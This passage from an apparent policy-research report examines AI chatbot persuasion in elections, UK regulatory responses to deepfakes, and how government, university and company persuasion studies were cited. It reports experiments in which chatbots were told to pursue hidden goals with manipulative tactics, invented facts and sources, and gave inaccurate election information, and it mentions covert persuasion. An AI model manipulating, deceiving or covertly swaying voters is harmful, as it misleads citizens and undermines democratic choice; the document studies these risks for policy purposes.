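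Stockwell warned the MPs against reading too much into such numbers. He said millions of people might view a deepfake without changing their attitudes or behaviour, because it is only one of many things they see during a campaign. The same caution applies to low counts. Sixteen viral cases show that AI fakes were not widespread in the 2024 campaign, but they do not show whether AI persuaded anyone in some other way.

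### Why deepfakes suit a regulator

Deepfakes of candidates are usually public, so software can search for them, staff can count them, and platforms can label or remove them. They also tend to make a single factual claim that someone can quickly check. Three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She had not withdrawn, and she won the election.

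Vijay Rangarajan, the Electoral Commission's chief executive, told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee on 21 April (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that the regulator's method is "provenance-agnostic", because finding out who made a deepfake can take months, by which time the election is over. If the content is wrong, the commission tries to have it removed or contradicts it in public. He was especially concerned about falsehoods about the election process itself, such as a claim that the vote has been cancelled. In October he said it was not the commission's role to judge candidates' rival claims in a campaign.

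This method would not work on a persuasive chatbot. The commission would have no post to find, and most of what the chatbot told voters might be true. Its inaccurate claims would mostly be about immigration, taxes or hospitals, the sort of claims Rangarajan wants to leave to the candidates. He would also have no obvious offence to pursue, because campaigns are meant to change voters' minds.

British election law controls campaign money. A party that hired a company to run a chatbot during the regulated period before an election would have to account for the cost, but its accounts would not show what the chatbot had told anyone. The spending limits also apply for only part of the electoral cycle. Alan Renwick, a professor at University College London, told the same session that Parliament should look again at those limits because so much campaigning now takes place outside them.

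Rangarajan has come closest to discussing private persuasion when talking about social media algorithms. He told the MPs that a platform might quietly promote posts of one political leaning and suppress those of another, and that users would think their feed was ordinary. By October the commission thought it had found signs of this, and Ball reports Rangarajan's view that British law offered no solution. Like persuasion in AI conversations, such bias is spread over many private screens, with no single false item to remove. But researchers can set up test accounts and compare the feeds, which is harder with conversations because they depend on what each person types.

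Other forms of AI campaigning are easier to observe. The Nottingham AI Safety Initiative told the inquiry about "Danny Bones", an AI-generated persona whose makers produced paid content for a registered party during the Gorton and Denton by-election of 2026. Journalists found the persona because influencers seek a public audience. The law did not require the party to label the content as AI-generated, and the Initiative recommended that the law should require this. A labelling rule could also cover a party's official chatbot, but a group that wanted its chatbot to persuade people covertly would ignore the rule.

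### The bill, the alerts and the rejected ban

The Electoral Commission's pilot, which covered England, Scotland and Wales, tested whether staff could act on deepfakes in time. In its launch notice, the commission said that a human analyst would review every suspected deepfake, and that the commission might ask a platform to delete content but would not delete anything itself. It sought technical help from a Home Office innovation unit that evaluates detection tools. AISI was a less obvious partner because its experiments measure how AI affects people's opinions, not whether an image is genuine.

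In October, Rangarajan announced plans to alert candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing, which is roughly how long he thinks one takes to go viral. But he doubted that his organisation was the right body to monitor social media on a large scale, and thought others could do it better. A unit like the one the students had proposed could fill that role, though he did not name AISI or mention persuasion benchmarks.

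Putting any of this into law proved difficult. When an MP asked in April whether the government had missed an opportunity in the bill, Rangarajan admitted that the commission "could not come up with the legislative provision" it wanted. New criminal offences would take too long to enforce to prevent the damage. Since the commission could not draft a clause on deepfakes, it was unlikely to propose one on private conversations.

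Campaigners drafted clauses for the bill, but several were rejected on procedural grounds. Full Fact proposed a legal duty on social media companies to help users judge what they see, including by labelling AI content, but the amendment was ruled outside the bill's scope. Phoebe Arnold, the charity's policy manager, told the May session that the Public Bill Office had rejected another amendment, which would have given legal force to an elections code of practice for online platforms. Demos's plan for a public library of paid political advertisements did reach the committee stage, where the Labour MP Emily Darlington put it forward.

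These rulings may partly explain why no clause on AI persuasion emerged. A bill about registration, voting and donations has little room for rules on how a chatbot argues, even if the evidence for them is good. Donations were easier to legislate on. Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records a new clause in the Commons debate of 2 September that would require parties to treat cryptoasset donations as coming from an impermissible donor. The clause lists which kinds of gift, subscription and payment count. It is much harder to write a definition that covers persuasive chatbots but excludes persuasive human volunteers.

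The bill then went to the House of Lords, where its first print is dated 3 September (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). At the end of November, several peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians. They cited the Connolly video and one in which the Conservative MP George Freeman appeared to defect to Reform UK (Mortimer, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, 2026). Freeman had gone to the police, who told him the video did not meet the legal test for a crime.

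Ministers rejected the ban because they said there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real online. This is a fair objection to an offence that requires proof that AI made a video, but a weaker one to an offence of knowingly showing a candidate saying something they never said, since the candidate can deny saying it and how the video was forged hardly matters. The problem is harder still with chatbots, because outsiders cannot examine a conversation they don't know took place.

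One proposal from campaigners did overlap with the *Science* results. Azzurra Moores of Demos suggested to the committee in May that AI companies should have to keep their chatbots accurate and limit their bias during regulated election periods. Demos had tested five services, including ChatGPT and Grok, and found factual errors in 34.1% of their answers about elections. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*, the chatbots gave a wrong date for election day, invented a candidate and made up an expenses scandal.

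AISI's study of voters was more reassuring than Demos's study, but the two measured different things. AISI tested what people believed about national issues such as climate change, while Demos checked the chatbots' answers. A chatbot can be accurate on climate policy but wrong about a council candidate. Moores did not cite the *Science* study, which would have strengthened her case by showing that a chatbot told to argue with facts can become less accurate. An opponent of her proposal could just as fairly have cited AISI's study of voters.

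Some campaigners have appealed directly to political parties. The Electoral Reform Society's *Four steps to protect our elections from AI interference* describes one joint letter, whose signatories included the consumer campaigner Martin Lewis and the Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales. Voluntary promises have a poor record here. Only four parties signed Full Fact's pledge to campaign honestly in 2024, and Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats did not.

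On 25 November, the newest item on the UK Parliament's *Modernising Elections* page was a letter from two cabinet ministers about a "Democratic Resilience Task and Finish Group". The committee's other papers that autumn were a letter from the democracy minister and a note on an event with young people.

### The American midterms

American campaigners were also mainly concerned with falsehoods and fakes before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back when researchers raised common falsehoods about rigged voting machines and mass fraud. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. In October the Center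 found that chatbots would still produce images supporting false claims about elections.

Like AISI's study of voters, the first of these results is encouraging because a chatbot that nobody has told to take sides will often correct a false belief. The *Science* experiments concern chatbots that have been told to take sides. A model could pass the Center's test on conspiracy theories and still argue very effectively for one party's tax policy. The Center also examined the chatbots' output, not its effect on readers.

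Ahmed opens with an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 false stories in small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it had stopped the operation. Here again, investigators can count the invented journalists and the articles, which have dates and web addresses. OpenAI also had the operators' conversations with its model, while a British or American election regulator would have had only the published articles.

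### Would the effects survive in a real election?

A regulator that could see private conversations might still reasonably doubt that it could learn much about elections from the experiments. The sceptics include Felix Simon, the Oxford academic who advised readers not to panic yet, and the economist Karthik Tadepalli. They argue that researchers pay participants for attention that campaigns have to win, and that opinions that shift in an experiment may shift back before polling day. They also argue that if chatbots could move voters as easily as the average effects in experiments suggest, large effects should have turned up by now in a real election.

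Rangarajan called online disinformation in recent British elections "the dog that has not barked", though he thought the threat was growing fast. Full Fact concluded that traditional political spin and misleading stories on social media had shaped the 2024 campaign more than sophisticated deepfakes had. The International AI Safety Report was also cautious about the effects of AI persuasion outside the laboratory.

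However, these observers were mostly looking for public content. The commission's scanner could process three million posts without detecting any private conversations with chatbots. The election result might not reveal an effect either. If chatbots moved one voter in a hundred towards a party, that could decide a close constituency, but polls routinely miss by more than one point, and analysts would attribute the change to the economy or a late scandal. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence only against very large ones.

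It would be equally wrong to treat a lack of visibility as evidence that AI influences voters. Better data might settle some of this. Hanno Fenech of the Center for Countering Digital Hate told the May session that researchers were still waiting for the legal access to platform data that Parliament had made possible in 2025. However, access to social media feeds would not by itself let researchers see chatbot conversations, and few voters would want a regulator to read theirs. A field experiment would be less intrusive if voters agreed to take part and used a chatbot as they normally do.

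Fading limits the influence of AI persuasion, but how much it matters depends on timing. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a conversation in the last few days of a campaign could still influence a vote. At the April session, the MP Andrew Lewin recalled a report that about 15% of people had made up their minds in the last week before the 2024 election. Every other campaign is also competing for their attention in that week.

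In the experiments on petitions and donations, people signed real petitions and gave away real money. This addresses a different doubt, that people change their survey answers only to please the researcher. But the researchers had paid participants to take part, so these results do not show that a campaign could get anyone to start a conversation with an AI.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguished between getting a message to voters and changing their minds once they receive it. They measured persuasion in survey experiments and used simulations to add the cost of reaching voters. They estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend between $48 and about $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

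On those figures, a campaign with $1 million could persuade 10,000 voters by traditional means, or between 13,000 and 21,000 with chatbots. That advantage is useful but not revolutionary, and campaigns may not be able to get it on a large scale. Chen and colleagues found traditional methods much easier to expand, since a campaign can always buy more advertising but can't as easily find more people who want to debate its chatbot. They also found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had seen them, a more modest result than the Nottingham students gave the committee.

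The students also claim that the cost per voter interaction is "approaching zero". That may be true of generating a reply, but most of the estimated $48 or more is spent on reaching people, and cheaper models will do little to reduce that cost. In Britain, where the law caps campaign spending, the saving could still matter, because a party at its limit can gain an advantage only by getting more votes for the same money.

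The companies that run popular chatbots don't have to pay for people's attention. The British voters in AISI's survey who consulted chatbots about the 2024 election did so without being paid. Full Fact (2026) expects chatbots and AI search tools to become mainstream sources of political information by the next general election. If a company, or someone who had tampered with its model, gave a chatbot a political slant, the sceptics' point about paid participants would be much weaker. The closest evidence on this is Kalla's test of covert persuasion during everyday use, which found a small effect and so favours the sceptics for now.

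## Government, university and company studies compared

A few people brought the *Science* study into policy debates, but they might have used it whoever its authors were. The ideal test would be to publish the same paper with and without AISI's name on it and see who used each version. The closest real case is from 4 December 2025, when *Science* and *Nature* each published a large study of political persuasion by chatbots. Five of the *Science* study's ten authors had posts at AISI, while the *Nature* study's eight authors were all from universities.

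### The 2025 *Nature* study

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could change how people felt about the main candidates in a real election. The team came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Cornell, the University of Regina and the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

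Two people worked on both papers. Hause Lin led the *Nature* study and helped host the models for the *Science* one. David Rand was a senior author of both, and Hackenburg and colleagues list him among the people who conceived and designed the *Science* experiments. The two studies also used the same basic method. Participants gave ratings before and after a typed conversation, and the researchers used an AI fact-checker.

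About two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans placed themselves on a scale from strong support for Kamala Harris to strong support for Donald Trump. Some then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 19, while others picked a personal quality such as integrity or competence. After they explained their choice in writing, a chatbot argued for one of the candidates over three rounds of messages. Within the chatbot, one AI agent decided whether to search the web, another ran the search, and a third wrote the reply.

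The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier experiments. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.5 points. The team ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections, with 1,530 and 2,118 people. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports much larger shifts among opposition voters there, of about 10 points, which Rand called "a shockingly large effect".

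Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The gaps below are between people whose chatbot argued for the candidate and people whose chatbot argued for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Gap in stated votes for the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 points |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 points |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 points |
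| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 points |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 points |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 points |

Nobody in these three experiments talked to a neutral chatbot, so each gap combines the support one chatbot gained with the support the opposing chatbot took away. Comparing people's answers before and after the conversation gives a smaller figure for Harris, 2.1 points. The *Science* study's average of 9.4 points came from a comparison with a control group, so it isn't comparable to the 3.9 points for Harris, even though both were measured on scales from 0 to 100.

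The American chatbots also made supporters of their own side slightly more likely to say they would vote, by about 2.5 points on another 0–100 scale. The team found no such overall gain in Canada. In a fourth experiment, which did include a control chatbot, 501 people discussed a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the effects in this experiment reached double digits.

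Both papers identify the use of facts and evidence as the main mechanism of persuasion. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his share of stated votes by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, and by 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid them. The papers also found roughly similar persistence, with about a third of the American effect left after a month, compared with about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect in the *Science* study. The *Nature* team also found that chatbots in all three countries made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate, a result Hackenburg and colleagues did not report.

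Accounts of the study differ on whether participants knew what the chatbot was for. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to Lin and colleagues' supplementary notes on the American experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and revealed its real instructions afterwards. The researchers' own notes are the better source, and the difference matters to an official deciding whether this was persuasion or manipulation.

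### A hand count of policy citations

Without figures from Overton or Altmetric, two commercial services that track mentions of research in policy documents, this comparison has to rely on a hand count, and its reliability depends on the rule for including texts. The count includes any text that cites at least one of the two studies, appeared after both were published on 4 December 2025, and either came from a parliament, government, international body or think tank or was submitted to one as evidence. It excludes what AISI and the authors' universities published about their own work.

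Three texts meet this criterion: John Slinger's written question to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; evidence sent to MPs by the Nottingham AI Safety Initiative, a student society; and an article on chatbots and political persuasion from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank.

| Studies cited | Texts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* study only | Slinger's question | 1 |
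| *Nature* study only | none | 0 |
| Both | Nottingham AI Safety Initiative, AEI | 2 |

The *Science* study therefore has 1 + 2 = 3 citations and the *Nature* study has 0 + 2 = 2. One more text citing only the *Nature* study would make the counts equal. Such texts may well exist, because the search looked for uses of the government studies, mostly at Westminster, and would easily have missed texts from a Canadian committee or a Polish ministry. At Westminster, people more often cited neither study, as in the committee hearings on AI and elections.

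The rule excludes the International AI Safety Report because the *Science* preprint came out before the report's cut-off date and the *Nature* article came out after it. Including the report would change the count to four against two, but the extra citation would have more to do with the preprint's early release than with AISI.

Academic citations provide a rough baseline for judging whether AISI's name led policy writers to cite the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues more often. An index run by Prolific, the recruitment website, lists 12 citations for that study and three for *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. Academics presumably care less than officials do about whether an author works for a ministry, so this four-to-one lead probably has other causes, such as the preprint or the size of the experiments. If those causes influenced policy writers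 equally, the *Science* study would lead by four to one among them even without AISI's name, but it leads by only three to two. The numbers are far too small to show that the name reduced policy citations, but there is no sign that it increased them.

### The same lead author, without AISI

Kobi Hackenburg's earlier study of single political messages allows a comparison within one research group. Two of his five co-authors, Ben Tappin and Helen Margetts, also worked on the *Science* study. The earlier study had 25,982 participants and covered 24 models, five more than the *Science* study. The International AI Safety Report's section on manipulation cites it twice and the later paper eight times. The later paper has three times the participants and four times the citations, which leaves little of the difference in citations to attribute to its government affiliation.

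The two studies share a lead author but differ in many other ways. Participants in the earlier study read one short message, which is very unlike the conversations people now have with chatbots. Its main finding, that greater model size brings diminishing returns, is also less useful to someone writing about growing risks. These differences would favour the *Science* study whoever had employed its authors.

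The comparison could also understate the effect of an AISI affiliation. By the time Bengio and colleagues were writing the 2026 edition, Hackenburg worked at AISI and was one of their informal reviewers. If his job there made people take his research more seriously, the older university paper would have benefited too, narrowing the gap between the two papers.

A university study has since directly challenged the research group's government work. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments at Yale with 19,145 participants and seven newer models. They used the exact wording of the *Science* study's fact-heavy prompt. In their first experiment, it did no better overall than a plain instruction to persuade. With GPT-4.1 it did much worse, raising the share of people who took the chatbot's side by 12.7 percentage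 points, compared with 17.1 under the plain prompt. Across the two experiments, the fact-heavy prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive.

Chen and colleagues tested only two issues, immigrants' college fees and the minimum wage, compared with 707 in the *Science* study, so their results do not straightforwardly refute it. But the results do mean that the advice a regulator might take from the *Science* paper depends on the model. Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with real campaign videos, which neither of the December 2025 papers did directly. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points, and a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

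Chen and colleagues posted their preprint in March 2026, a month before the Nottingham students asked MPs to have models tested on the density of their factual claims. The students' proposal relies partly on a pattern that the preprint had failed to find in GPT. If policy writers keep citing only the *Science* result for years, they might trust its authors more, or they might read *Science* and not follow preprints.

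### Companies testing their own models

Companies were measuring persuasion before AISI published anything on it. In April 2024 Anthropic released *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study with 3,832 participants. The researchers chose 28 subjects on which few people have fixed views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. People and five of Anthropic's Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for the 56 claims. Other participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again.

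Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, changed readers' views about as much as arguments by people. The average change was slightly larger for arguments by people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones. As a check, the researchers showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers barely changed.

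Anthropic's study and the *Science* study conflict on whether fabrication makes a model more persuasive. The most persuasive of Anthropic's four prompts let the model invent facts and sources, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no gain when they told a model to fabricate. Both results could be right because the designs differ, and people who read a single text, as in Anthropic's study, can't ask where a statistic came from. A policy writer arguing that lies persuade would still find more support in the company's study than in the government's.

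Anthropic published the study on its own website with a policy memo, so the company clearly hoped officials would read it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it among 13 sources for the general fear that AI could become very persuasive. Chen and colleagues leave it out of the nine works they list at the start as examples of the growing research on the subject. Bengio and colleagues' table of seven experiments includes one from Anthropic, marked with an asterisk for industry, but it is the company's sabotage experiment rather than this study.

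Google DeepMind's study is closer to the government's in design. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). For one group, the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it the hidden goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive. A control group turned over cards with one-sided information. Participants could then commit themselves in principle and commit money.

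This is a stricter comparison than the one in the *Science* study because the control group also saw a slanted case. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. Results differed between subjects and between countries, and the model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. A company that counts tactics in transcripts to avoid the expense of recruiting people may therefore misjudge the danger.

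Akbulut and colleagues cite the *Science* and *Nature* studies in consecutive sentences and give them equal weight. They also discuss the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice when defining manipulation, so the influence of regulation on research is at least as visible here as the reverse. The company had already used part of the results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and in a report under its safety framework. A company study can therefore affect a product decision without being cited in a policy document.

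OpenAI rated its models on persuasion until April 2025, when it dropped the category. Akbulut and colleagues list it, with Meta and Anthropic, among developers that mention manipulation or related ideas in their model documents. Such a mention gives legislators much less to cite than an experiment with a sample size and a measured effect.

### What else could explain a difference

The studies differ in so many ways that government authorship is only one candidate explanation for any gap in citations.

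| Study | Authors' employers | Participants | Models | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*) | AISI and universities | 76,977 | 19 | Conversation |
| Lin and colleagues (*Nature*) | Universities | about 6,450 | 12 | Conversation |
| Hackenburg's earlier study | Universities | 25,982 | 24 | Single message |
| Chen and colleagues | University | 19,145 | 7 | Conversation |
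| Anthropic | Company | 3,832 | 5 | Single argument |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Company | 10,101 | 1 | Conversation |

The *Science* study had about 12 times as many participants as the *Nature* study, or between six and seven times as many if the number of different people was nearer 42,000, so comparing the two overstates the value of AISI's name. Government support accounts for some of that size, however. Hackenburg and colleagues list AISI's parent department as a funder, and AISI staff helped to train and host the models. The effect of size should therefore be discounted when judging whether AISI's name mattered, but not when deciding whether to fund a government institute, because the funding partly pays for the ability to run very large experiments.

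The *Science* study has a similar but weaker advantage in the range of models it covered. Hackenburg's earlier study covered the most models and still got fewer citations, so the number of models alone can't explain much of the difference. The range of techniques the *Science* study compared is a more plausible advantage.

The government and university studies appeared in *Science* and *Nature*, which have similar prestige, so neither study gains much advantage from its journal. Each journal also ran a commentary on both papers, by Vargiu and Nai in *Nature* and by Argyle in *Science* (*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*). Anyone who read either commentary learned of both studies, which would tend to even out their citations and hide a real preference for one. Journal publication gives the government study a large advantage over the company studies, because Anthropic published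 on its website and Google DeepMind's team released a preprint.

The two journal articles came out on the same day, but Hackenburg and colleagues had released a preprint of the *Science* study about four and a half months earlier. This favours the *Science* study even in a count that starts in December, because officials and advisers had already had time to hear of it. Timing both helped and hurt Anthropic's study, which came out 20 months before the journal articles but tested models that were long out of date by the end of 2025.

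Country probably matters more than any of these. All the participants in the *Science* study were British and discussed British issues, and two of the three policy texts in the count are British. This makes AISI's name look more valuable than it is, and a count of Canadian or Polish policy texts would have the opposite bias. The one American text, from AEI, fits this explanation. It mentions both journals but starts with the *Nature* study and describes the Harris and Trump experiment in detail.

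The *Nature* study should be more relevant wherever people are worried about elections, because it measured stated votes. Slinger asked about political campaigns, so it would have suited his question better than the study he cited. The choice of subject also depends partly on who runs the study. A government institute could hardly set chatbots to campaign for named candidates in its own country's elections, and a finding that chatbots are less accurate when they argue for the right would put civil servants in a difficult position.

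Press coverage didn't consistently favour either study. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* leads with the *Nature* study, while Science Media Centre España's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* presents the two together as the work of teams "with some authors in common". In Britain the *Science* study had the advantage. AISI, the Oxford Internet Institute, the LSE and the University of Oxford all announced it within eight days, and Slinger's question followed from the last of these announcements. This, too, makes the government study look stronger in a British count. But if newspapers paid attention because a government body was involved, the coverage is part of the effect of that body's name, and removing the influence of coverage would remove part of the effect being studied.

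Some of the authors also advise policy bodies, and three of them were involved in the International AI Safety Report. Their involvement could have raised the number of citations in that report for reasons largely unrelated to a government label, since one of the three, Margetts, works at Oxford. This matters less in the hand count, which excludes that report. Rand's contacts should not affect the main comparison, because he worked on both papers.

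### Who got the credit

A government name can add weight to a study only if people see it, and the *Guardian* displayed it prominently the day after publication. *AI sways political opinions using false facts* (Milmo, 2025) attributed the findings to "the UK government's AI security body" in its first sentence. The headline implies that falsehoods were what persuaded people, but the study found no evidence of this.

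The announcements by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Hackenburg and Margetts shared the credit, while LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) opens with the school's own authors. The paper lists AISI first among its affiliations, but the two corresponding authors give Oxford and LSE email addresses, so officials would send questions about the study to a university.

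Slinger cited *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) as a University of Oxford publication. The press release's first sentence describes the research as a joint study with AISI. Further down, it introduces Hackenburg mainly as a doctoral student at Oxford and mentions his job at AISI once. If Slinger read the opening, he knew that the government had helped to produce the evidence he was putting to a minister. He did not use the point, although a question about what the department had done with its own institute's findings would have been harder to answer in general terms. He may have named Oxford simply because that is the usual way to cite a press release.

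The other two policy texts also offer little support for the idea that AISI's name gave the research more authority. The Nottingham students named the journal but not AISI, and AEI introduces both studies by their journals. AISI's name was therefore most visible in a newspaper and least visible in texts written to influence policy.

Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), which reported the company's own study, also names the source at the start of its headline. This may warn readers that a developer is describing its own product. The *Guardian*'s "according to" similarly identifies the government as the source. Two articles from different outlets, published 20 months apart, can't show whether readers trusted one institution more than the other.

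In a small, mostly British set of policy texts, the study with government authors had one more citation than its closest university equivalent. The study's sample size, early preprint, British participants and extra publicity at home would all tend to produce such a lead even if policy writers gave no weight to AISI's name, and the texts that make up the lead don't use the name. This is a reason to doubt that the name made a large difference to public citations. It could still have made a modest difference, since three texts are too few to detect one, and citations don't record anything AISI staff told officials in private. A much better test would be to search policy documents in Britain, the United States, Canada and Poland, using the same rule for both papers. If AISI's name matters in itself, the *Science* study should be cited more even in the three countries where the *Nature* team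 recruited its voters.

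## What research on policymakers says about the source of evidence

The *Science* and *Nature* papers differ in too many ways for citation counts to show how much AISI's name mattered. An experiment can isolate the effect of a name by showing officials identical text and changing only the stated author or sender. Researchers have run such experiments with civil servants in Canada and local politicians in Spain. None tested a government institute as the source or used a finding about AI, but the results show how much a name can matter and at what point in a decision.

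### The same text under different names

*Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2016) reports an experiment with 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments. The analysts read summaries of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy for couples, and judged how credible each summary was. For many of the analysts, Doberstein switched the authors' names without changing the text.

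The first round, in British Columbia, produced very large differences, which Doberstein describes in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* An excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage articles when it was correctly attributed. When analysts thought University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. When a paper by Toronto economists was attributed to a left-leaning think tank, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68%. For an analyst with an even chance of giving a higher rating, the first change would raise that chance to about 80% and the second would cut it to about 24%.

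*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) found the same pattern in three more provinces, and the sources that analysts saw as more ideological did worst. Doberstein tested universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, so it is unclear where a government institute would rank. The *Science* paper also had university authors, so if academic names add credibility, AISI's name may have added little more.

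*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) measured whether politicians acted on evidence, rather than how credible they rated it. Most of the 5,678 Spanish municipalities in the experiment received a summary of research which found that small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page increased overnight stays by 9%. The advice cost little to follow and had no obvious political slant. Some municipalities got it from a think tank or newspaper that shared the local government's politics, some from one on the opposite side, and some from a professor at the LSE. A control group got nothing. The researchers then tracked for seven months which towns made the recommended changes.

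| Sender | Municipalities that made the changes | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 2.55% | |
| Think tank with the same politics | 4.23% | +1.68 pp |
| Newspaper with the same politics | 4.22% | +1.67 pp |
| LSE professor | 3.49% | +0.94 pp |
| Newspaper with opposing politics | 2.96% | +0.41 pp |
| Think tank with opposing politics | 2.74% | +0.19 pp |

The published version, Garcia-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2026), reports a 65% increase in adoption when the sender was politically aligned. That figure is correct, but each group had only about 950 municipalities, so roughly 16 more municipalities adopted the advice in the aligned think tank's group than in the control group. The LSE's smaller gain could easily be due to chance. Researchers who tried to predict the results expected 28% of municipalities to act on the LSE professor's advice, eight times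 the share that did.

A later survey of 951 local politicians used a paper that, like the persuasion study, had appeared in *Science*. The paper had found that road signs showing the number of traffic deaths cause more accidents. All the politicians were told where it had been published, and only the sender varied, but their belief in the result still depended on the sender. Belief was 18 points higher among those who heard about it from a think tank on their own side, and 21 points higher among those who heard about it from the LSE, than among those who heard about it from a think tank on the opposing side.

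The source of the advice seems to have affected belief more than attention. In the Wikipedia experiment, every email came from the same neutral research centre, and recipients learned who was behind the advice only after opening the email. They then clicked through to the details at similar rates whoever the source was. If British officials behave the same way, AISI's name would do little to make them open a paper but might affect whether they believed it.

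Both Spanish experiments varied who passed on the research, not who did it. This distinction matters for the persuasion studies because they reached MPs through a student society and a university press office. A Labour MP might have trusted Slinger's account of the *Science* study because Slinger is a Labour MP, regardless of what they thought of AISI.

An experiment on the British and German public comes closer to testing the effect of naming a source like AISI. Heinzel and Liese (2021), in *Expert authority and support for COVID-19 measures in Germany and the UK*, asked about 2,000 people in each country in May 2020 whether they supported restrictions such as closing workplaces. One group read a recommendation with no named source. In Britain, each of the other groups read that it came from one of four sources, which were the health department, the government-affiliated National Institute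 for Health Research, Oxford University and the World Health Organization (WHO). Naming the department or the institute made no detectable difference on average, and naming Oxford slightly reduced support.

The averages across the two countries combined opposite reactions. People who doubted an institution's expertise supported the restrictions less when it recommended them, while the WHO's name increased support among those who rated its expertise very highly. In the British results alone, though, this split did not appear for the health department or the institute. The participants were members of the public in a pandemic rather than officials reading a briefing, and most had probably made up their minds about lockdowns by May. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a British government name automatically makes advice more convincing.

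### What officials weigh besides the source

The effect of a study's source matters less if officials care much more about something else. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of invented programmes in housing, criminal justice and staff wellbeing, and asked which programme, if either, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of each description, but the source of the research was not one of them.

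| Change in the description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 pp |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 pp |
| Lower instead of higher cost | +5.7 pp |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 pp |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | +4.2 pp |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 pp |
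| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 pp (not significant) |

These results cast some doubt on the idea that the *Science* study was cited simply because of its size. But in *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found that Brazilian mayors valued studies with larger samples more, and Nakajima (2021) found the same preference among American education officials. Spohn and colleagues' participants had to consider 15 features at once, so they may have paid little attention to sample size. Spohn and colleagues' largest sample was also about 5,000, so they did not test whether officials care about the difference between the *Nature* study's 6,450 participants and the *Science* study's 77,000.

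The units used to report an effect may matter more than either the sample or the author. When Spohn and colleagues described a large effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points, American officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend the programme. Hackenburg and colleagues' abstract also uses percentage changes, so a 2.3-point gain from better prompting appears as 27%. If British officials react the same way, that choice of unit could have added more to the paper's influence than AISI's name did.

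The American officials also rated the same evaluation as more rigorous when its result was large, even though a surprisingly large result is often a reason to check the method. This bias would lead officials to favour the 26.5-point figure, which comes from the most persuasive conversations with initial opponents, over the more representative 9.4 points.

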